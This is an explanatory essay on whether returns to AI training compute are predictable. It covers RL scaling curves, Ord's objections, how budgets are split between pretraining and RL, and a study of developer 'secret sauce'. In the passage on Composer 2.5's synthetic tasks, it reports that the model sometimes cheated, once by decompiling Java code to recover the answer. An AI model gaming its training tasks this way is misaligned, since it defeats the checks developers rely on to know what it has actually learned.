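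In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. They also forecast the performance of a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, at up to 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. Joint training on mathematics and code followed its fitted curves too.

The ceiling varied between recipes. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin they found between repeated runs. Changing the loss function also raised it. ScaleRL, their own combination of existing methods, reached a higher ceiling than recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax. Larger batches and longer answers made the model improve more slowly at first but reach a higher level in the end,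 like the slow recipe above.

A second set of experiments makes these differences look less dramatic. Each experiment undid one choice in the finished ScaleRL recipe. Most of these variants ended up near the same ceiling, and the main difference was that they got there more slowly. Going back to a common older loss function, for example, lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. By the formula, reaching nine tenths of the total gain then takes about 3.5 times the compute needed to reach half of it, instead of 3.0 times. Several of the improvements probably guard against the same instabilities, so a recipe can do without one of them if it has the others. This supports the thesis, because two competent teams could make different choices and still reach similar results, although a team that got several things wrong might not.

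However, the forecasts covered only a doubling or tripling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined both limits. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

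Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable, and on average both fitted the data nearly perfectly. Afterwards the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The quality of the early fits did not show which run would flatten. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of how RL shifts a system between reasoning strategies, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, which would explain why each has supporters.

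Their forecasts worked well for mathematics tests but less well for coding and planning. After RL on the same mathematics problems, Qwen's and Google's Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. The effects of RL spending may therefore be predictable only for the skill that a developer trains.

Whether RL appears to help also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Especially in mathematics, RL tended to raise the share of problems that the model solved in one attempt but lower the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original model could rarely do, Cheng and colleagues instead saw both rates rise, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

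Amodei's claim that Anthropic saw log-linear gains across a wide variety of tasks is broader than anything in these experiments. It would be strong evidence for the thesis if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic has not published the data. The most similar result from another closed developer is in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which shows log-linear growth in success on the training tasks, both in one attempt and in sixteen, and smooth improvement on tasks the model had not seen. Meta plotted these results against training steps, not compute. If a model's answers get longer during training, later steps use more compute, and the same gains would look less steep against compute. The plots support Amodei's general point that a well-run RL programme at a large company can improve steadily, but they don't show where the improvement ends.

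### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that RL scales far worse than its recent successes suggest. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer a question, mostly by reasoning for longer.

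Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's reasoning before disputing it. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The RL line is therefore roughly half as steep. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, the same gain at half the slope takes twice as many factors of ten, and Ord concluded that RL would need about 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. Calculating from the rounded scores gives a figure closer to 4,000. Ord found a similar pattern in o3's training curve and in comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5.

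Scaling RL could still be worthwhile at first, because companies had been using so little compute for it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected the gains that needed little extra compute to run out soon, leaving developers to rely on longer reasoning, which requires more compute every time someone uses the model.

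Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. It was less convinced by Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of total compute. Better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the slope for ScaleRL was more than twice that for GRPO, the older method.

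This last reply weakens Ord's figure the most. The 10,000 is calculated with the slope in an exponent, so doubling the slope would cut it to 100. A number that changes so much with the choice of algorithm can't be a general property of RL. But the reply is also a problem for the thesis, because if better methods can double the return on each tenfold increase in compute, developers with different methods won't necessarily get the same returns.

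Epoch AI also pointed out that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens to get about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the total cost. This is a good answer to the worry about lasting costs to users, but it is irrelevant to how steeply RL improves a model.

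#### How much a model can learn from a reward

Ord's second argument, which appeared as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about how much information a model gets per token. Ord puts the amount in pretraining at up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can guess much of what comes next. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result carries at most one bit. Ord thinks an attempt at a long software task could run to a million tokens, in which case pretraining would provide up to about three million times as much information per token processed.

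The result carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 1% only about 0.08, because the model nearly always fails and another failure adds little information. This fits the S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at the start and the end.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that models may fall short of them by different amounts in the two kinds of training. The information also differs in value. Knowing whether a program works is always useful to someone learning to write programs, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little.

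A low rate of information per unit of compute doesn't by itself make the RL curve flatter. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining, its curve would lie further to the right but have the same slope. The curve flattens only if the rate keeps falling during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps.

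Developers have found ways to give models more feedback per attempt. In multi-teacher distillation, the teachers score every token the student writes, although they usually learned by RL with sparser rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another method, for attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. It then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produced with the hint. Ord had allowed that such clever approaches could make a difference.

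Ord's best guess was that RL would produce deep skill in the areas that developers train for and less of the unplanned, general improvement that came from pretraining. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results outside mathematics are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the study trained on a far narrower range of tasks than frontier laboratories do.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

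A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. Trying many different splits with a frontier model would be far too expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They built models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and took them through a small version of the usual stages:

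1. They pretrained the models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess.
2. They fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, which listed possible continuations in chess notation before choosing a move.
3. They ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every correct move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

For the RL experiments they used four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started from models that they had pretrained for different lengths of time. This gave them 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Few of the runs went on long enough to level off, so they described the results with a straight line:

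*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C* / *C*₀).

*R* is the success rate after RL, *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of pretraining tokens. *C* is RL compute and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function *f* gives the success rate at *C*₀, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in *C*.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost exactly. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. The gain from a given amount of RL therefore depends partly on pretraining. Since the main open-weight developers now pretrain on fairly similar amounts of text, this alone may not make their RL results very different.

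Shen and colleagues then used the formula to search for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. RL's share in the best results also rose in the actual runs. With the 20-million-parameter model, it went from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. Starting RL early on a weak model was a poor use of compute, and more pretraining eventually brought smaller gains than more RL.

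Applying the percentages to large models would be a mistake. DeepSeek used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro, about ten thousand times the largest budget in the search. The share rose by 8 percentage points while the models grew nearly fourteenfold. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 41% for a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, or 52% counting all 1.6 trillion. The chess experiments provide no evidence for choosing between these figures. The formula also assumes that RL keeps improving results along a straight line, which can't be true at much higher success rates.

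The best split between pretraining and RL depended on the goal. If the model had sixteen attempts at a puzzle, additional pretraining often helped more than additional RL. Chess is also a narrow skill, whereas a general-purpose model needs knowledge of history, medicine and many other subjects, which it won't get from practicing puzzles.

The link between good pretraining and good RL results has more support. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, which they tested at 14 points in training between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They didn't test the 20% to 28% figures this way. At a much larger scale, Cursor found that lowering the pretraining loss improved later RL performance, as Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Composer 2 is a coding model built on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

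It is less clear whether the best RL share keeps rising. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) worked out the best split of compute between training stages for a highly simplified learner. The learner first finds structure in unlabelled data, then gets a correction after every decision, and finally gets a reward only if a whole series of decisions is right. If the series has six decisions and the learner has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it earns a reward in one attempt out of 64. At 90%, it earns a reward more than half the time. RL is therefore very slow at first and then speeds up, and learning from examples beforehand shortens the slow period.

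In this model, the best RL share can rise over some ranges of budget and fall over others. Pretraining also limits what the learner can achieve, because later training can't repair features that the learner failed to pick up during pretraining. Patel and colleagues also found that poorer examples made it worth putting more of the budget into RL. Real networks can change their internal features during RL, so the model probably makes the limit too strict. Still, it shows that a trend over a small range of budgets need not continue at larger ones.

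Splitting the budget into two stages may not be the best approach. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training with a unified procedure on puzzles. After the same initial pretraining, staged training gave some of the best results at medium budgets, on puzzles like those in training. The unified procedure did better at smaller and larger budgets. If that held for large language models, the two-stage recipe would have suited the budgets of its time without being the best approach at every budget.

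### What developers report spending

The few published figures show RL growing from a negligible share of training compute to a large one within about two years. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek spent 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours on post-training, or about 0.2%. This presumably excludes the work on the R1 models, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. For R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone, Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining.

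The highest shares come from Cursor, which starts from a model that another company pretrained. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. The marketing firm Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the model's original pretraining. For Composer 2.5, in May 2026, Cursor put about 85% of total compute into its own further training and RL, as Creeta reported in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*.

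| Model | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | all post-training, as a share of GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL, relative to pretraining | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | RL, relative to pretraining | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | all post-training, relative to pretraining | more than 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor's further training and RL, as a share of total compute | about 85% |

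These figures don't measure the same thing. If the total for Composer 2.5 includes Moonshot's pretraining of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot did, but it used an unknown share of that for further pretraining on code. A developer that trains ten specialist teachers could reasonably count all ten RL runs or only the training of the final model.

RL's share of training can also differ depending on whether it is measured in operations or cost. In RL, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL stage with 20% of the operations takes a third of the chip time.

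Even if two developers reported precise and identical totals for RL compute, they could have used it quite differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. A larger model uses more compute for every token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published how they split compute between pretraining and RL for their current models. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training and more RL compute. If so, RL can improve a company's models substantially without new pretraining. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described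 pretraining as "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns." He expected pretraining to become attractive again once the easy gains from RL were gone.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that more RL may not make up for gaps in a model's knowledge of the world. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits a larger RL compute budget for the model's reasoning results, which are comparable to GPT-5's, but says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute overall.

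More RL also requires new tasks. As Composer 2.5 improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, which left it little to learn from them. Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by decompiling Java code to recover the answer. Extra compute would have helped little without people to supply new problems and catch this. In May, Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, so it was not relying on RL alone for its next step.

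## How much does method matter compared with compute?

Across the whole field, differences in compute explain more of the gap between models than any developer's methods do. This supports the premise that differences in stack are small next to differences in compute. The support is much weaker for comparing a few large developers with similar budgets, because a better method can easily decide whose model is ahead, and because the best study of the question relies on doubtful compute figures for some of the most important models.

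### The "secret sauce" study

That study is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, after adjusting them so that pure guessing scores zero. Then they fitted this equation:

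ln[*y* / (1 − *y*)] = β₀ + β × log₁₀(*C*) + δ + ν + ε.

- *y* is a model's score. The left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for a score of 80%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve in the score.
- *C* is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and β is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase. β₀ is a constant.
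- δ is shared progress, which is the same for all models released in the same period. The study has three periods.
- ν is the developer effect, or "secret sauce", which is the same for all of a developer's models. Ten large developers have their own values, measured against a group of small developers.
- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

This is the log-linear formula for test scores again, with log-odds in place of the score and effective compute split into parts. Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent compute multiplier. Shared progress between the first period and the last raised the log-odds by 0.692, and β is 0.789, so the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as in late 2024 to get the same score.

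For a model that scores 50%, the equation gives these results:

| Change | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the compute | 0.24 | 56% |
| 4 times the compute | 0.48 | 62% |
| 7.5 times (shared progress) | 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 times the compute | 0.79 | 69% |
| 61 times (largest developer effect) | 1.41 | 80% |
| 1,321 times the compute | 2.46 | 92% |

The gains shrink near the top of the range. Ten times the compute raises a model from 50% to 69%, but it raises a model that starts at 80% only to 90%.

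The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These percentages depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is very little compute for a language model. Starting at 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

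Breaking down the change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 avoids this problem. GPT-4.5's log-odds are 2.5 higher. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between OpenAI and Meta +0.3, and the individual models −1.3 (the sum is slightly off because of rounding). On these figures, compute more than accounts for the improvement, and OpenAI got less from its compute with GPT-4.5 than it usually does.

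Methods mattered much more for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, which took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that threshold with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction.

### Why compute comes out on top

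The amount of variation a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the sample. In this sample, the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the model at the 5th, a far wider range than any developer effect.

Large rivals are much closer in compute. The pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the Microsoft, Nvidia and Xiaomi models of 2026 seems to differ by at most about four times, which by this equation would lift a 50% score to 62%. The estimated gap in efficiency between DeepSeek and Microsoft is 26-fold, which would lift the same score to 75%. So if the developer effects were accurate and still held, method would matter more than compute among these companies. Even if a closed and an open developer differed tenfold in compute, the one with less would make up the difference if its methods were ten times as efficient.

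Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% among the major developers' models. Developer effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on which models are included. Between a third and a half of the variation remains unexplained, and much of that is between models from the same company. Even after adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Knowing which company built a model is therefore less useful for predicting how good it will be than we would expect if each company had a "secret sauce".

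The study doesn't test whether every developer gets the same return from each tenfold increase in compute, which the stronger version of the thesis requires. Its equation uses a single β because there were too few models to estimate one for each developer. Mertens and colleagues found no clear change in β over time. But when they included only major developers' models with above-median compute, β fell from 0.79 to 0.47. At that rate, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 61%, instead of 69%.

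### Are the compute figures right?

Mertens and colleagues say that compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold. They put Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6, a ratio of 10^3.7, or roughly 5,000, which matches their claim. The Llama 2 figure is solid because Meta published the model's size and number of training tokens. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4.5, so the researchers used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

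The GPT-4.5 figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. If the chips ran at 35% of that speed, the total would be between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have reached only about a third of the study's figure. Epoch AI also lists a lower estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it seems to have inferred this from test scores, which makes the estimate a poor way to check whether the scores came from compute.

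With β unchanged, the different estimates give these results:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Multiple of Llama 2 70B's | Contribution to the 2.5 rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the study) | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (larger cluster, longer run) | 630 | 2.2 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ (smaller cluster, shorter run) | 140 | 1.7 |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (apparently from test scores) | 80 | 1.5 |

Compute is still the largest contributor in every row, but in the lower three rows, better methods could have contributed too. The apparent inefficiency of GPT-4.5 also shrinks, and it disappears with the lowest estimate.

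Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and reported that scaling still dominated. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with 73.2%. Its log-odds are 1.8 higher than Llama 2's, and compute contributed 1.5 of that. (The published table gives the total as 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the table's own rows.)

This check, however, overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute. The study puts it at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the real figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million GPU-hours could not have supplied 10^25.8 FLOP even at the chips' full theoretical speed. With the lower figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute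 explains roughly 0.5 of the 1.8.

These calculations are rough because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β. Compute surely explains most of the difference between a very small model and a very large one, but the claim that it explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier is much less certain.

### What a developer effect includes

The coefficients for the ten developers translate into these multipliers, relative to small developers:

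| Developer | Log-odds (standard error) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Qwen | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

DeepSeek ranks last, which is surprising for a company known for doing a lot with little compute. Part of the reason is probably that the study counts all of V3's parameters, which makes the model look about 18 times less efficient than it was. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to be useful. A conventional 95% range for OpenAI runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times the small developers' efficiency. The study is therefore least informative about the closed laboratories, where a secret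 advantage would matter most.

At the top of the table, part of the advantage probably comes from larger models. Microsoft trained its Phi models on a lot of synthetic text, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. In an older example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute a company needs if it already has a good larger model, but some of what looks like better method is the result of compute that someone used earlier.

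A developer effect also includes any gains from training for the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard math problems, the gap between a developer's most and least efficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has trained for general mathematical skill or for a particular test. According to Fortune (2026), Meta faced accusations in April 2025 that it had trained a model on test sets, which a former executive denied.

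The data also end before most large-scale RL. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they didn't know how much compute the models used while answering. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though scale remained the largest factor. The results hardly reflect a developer's skill at building RL environments, which is now a large part of its stack.

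#### The case for data

The remaining part of a developer effect is the quality of the developer's data, which some people think matters most. James Betker, who had trained many generative models at OpenAI, argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that models with different designs converge on the same behavior if they train on the same data for long enough. For example, large enough image generators of two quite different designs produced the same images. Betker concluded that the dataset determines how a model behaves, and that architecture and training settings only affect how efficiently the model reaches that behavior.

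Betker gave no measurements, and the claim is about models with plenty of parameters and training time. It leaves open how much compute a better architecture saves. If Betker is right, the similar architectures that Raschka found are even weaker evidence of whether developers share a method.

Training nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, estimates that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are guesses by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, but they show how data could be the largest factor without dominating.

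The essay also rightly points out that some gains can be counted twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed and buys more, but the larger cluster runs at only 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted part of the gain twice. Amodei's estimate that methods improve fourfold a year may include some gains like this.

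### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the most important improvements in method are worth a larger multiple of compute to developers who have more of it, not the fixed multiple assumed so far. They started with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from.

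They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. They measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements and the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Effective compute is often calculated by multiplying gains in this way, so it can easily be overestimated.

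Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of notable 2023 models gave an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for balancing model size against data (Chinchilla scaling) multiplied this by 3.7, and the other improvements by a further 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, so that the factors add up, the two changes that depend on scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of the total.

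An invented example shows how an advantage can grow. Suppose the loss falls as *C*^(−0.06) with an old method and as *C*^(−0.09) with a new one. To match the new method at compute *C*, the old one then needs an amount proportional to *C*^1.5:

| Raw compute | Multiplier from the new method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² FLOP | 50 | 5 × 10²³ |

Both developers use the same method. One has 100 times as much raw compute as the other and ends up with 1,000 times as much effective compute.

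A developer with little compute can therefore copy a recipe perfectly and still gain less from it than one with more compute. It may also find the next recipe harder to discover, because an idea that works well at large scale can look useless in a small experiment. But these gains don't give one large laboratory an advantage over another of similar size, because both already use Transformers and have corrected the balance between model size and data.

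Scale-dependence also makes it harder to separate the effects of method and compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain over ordinary Transformers. Compared with an LSTM, however, the same series of models appears to become 63% more efficient every year, only because the models are getting larger. Some of what researchers have measured as steady progress in methods may therefore come from using more compute.

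Epoch AI finds this plausible but points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions depend on extrapolating by around five orders of magnitude, and the pattern might change at larger scales. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI thinks better data explains more easily. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. That range is too wide to show how much any particular laboratory gains from its methods.

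There is also evidence that useful research doesn't always need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments for about half of them used no more total compute than GPT-2's training, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. These figures cover only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or later tests on large models. A small team can probably still invent something important, but it may need a richer company to show that it works at scale.

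### The argument from Llama 3.1 405B

In 2024, people who thought compute mattered most could point to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that July. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and described the training in detail. The design was conservative, with no mixture of experts, yet the model came close to the best closed models. The argument was that if OpenAI or Anthropic had a secret method worth ten times the compute, they would have used it in runs of similar size and been far ahead, and that if a smaller company had such a method, the leaders would soon have adopted it.

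This is a reasonable argument against a very large advantage in pretraining at that time, but it can't rule out a modest one. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, a method as effective as doubling the compute raises a score of 80% to only about 84%, a difference that could easily come from the choice of test. A laboratory might also use a better method to build a smaller model that is cheaper to run, in which case the advantage wouldn't show in its scores.

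Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6 × 10²⁵, almost the same as Llama. These estimates don't support the argument, because Epoch worked them out from the models' test scores, using the relationship between compute and scores in other models. If OpenAI had reached GPT-4o's scores with a fifth of the compute, the estimate would have been the same.

The argument also dates from just before o1, whose gains came from RL. Comparing pretrained models could not have revealed that method.

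### Companies that used compute badly, then well

Meta's next models show that using a lot of training compute doesn't guarantee a good result. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it was also training a much larger version, Behemoth. Epoch AI estimates Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which exceeds that of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform the best rival models.

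Meta then spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining stack, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. When it released Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta said the new stack could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. The Decoder reported that Maverick had scored 18. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Muse Spark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

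This is strong evidence that method can matter a great deal at a company with plenty of compute, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Meta measured the saving by fitting scaling laws to small models, and efficiency gains can change with scale. It also hasn't published Muse Spark's total training compute. The jump from 18 to 52 reflects RL and longer reasoning as well as better pretraining.

The comparison with Maverick is also flattering, because Maverick was a year old and had been a disappointment. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year across the industry, Meta's improvement was roughly average. Meta does say that the new stack is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but those would not include the pretrained versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, which their developers keep private.

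Muse Spark kept improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that version 1.1 scored 53 in July, 1.2 scored 57 in August and the strongest version of 1.3 scored 62 in September, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The index seems to have changed since April, so these scores aren't comparable with the original 52. Meta went from a weak position to near the top in less than eighteen months. Its large budget must have helped, but it also had a large budget when it built Llama 4.

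GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, the same spending on post-training could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

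Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the test. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after learning to apply the new techniques to larger models, so compute still mattered. But while the techniques were new, a rival without them would have needed about ten times as much pretraining to keep up.

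## How methods and abilities pass from one developer to another

New training methods usually spread between AI developers within months, which is roughly the fourth premise of the thesis. Developers also train on text produced by rivals' models, and discussions of how laboratories catch up often confuse this with copying methods. A developer that fine-tunes on a rival's answers can get similar scores without knowing how the rival trained its model. Only the copying of methods supports the thesis, because it leads both developers to use the same recipe. The copying of outputs is another possible reason why open-weight models score nearly as well as closed ones.

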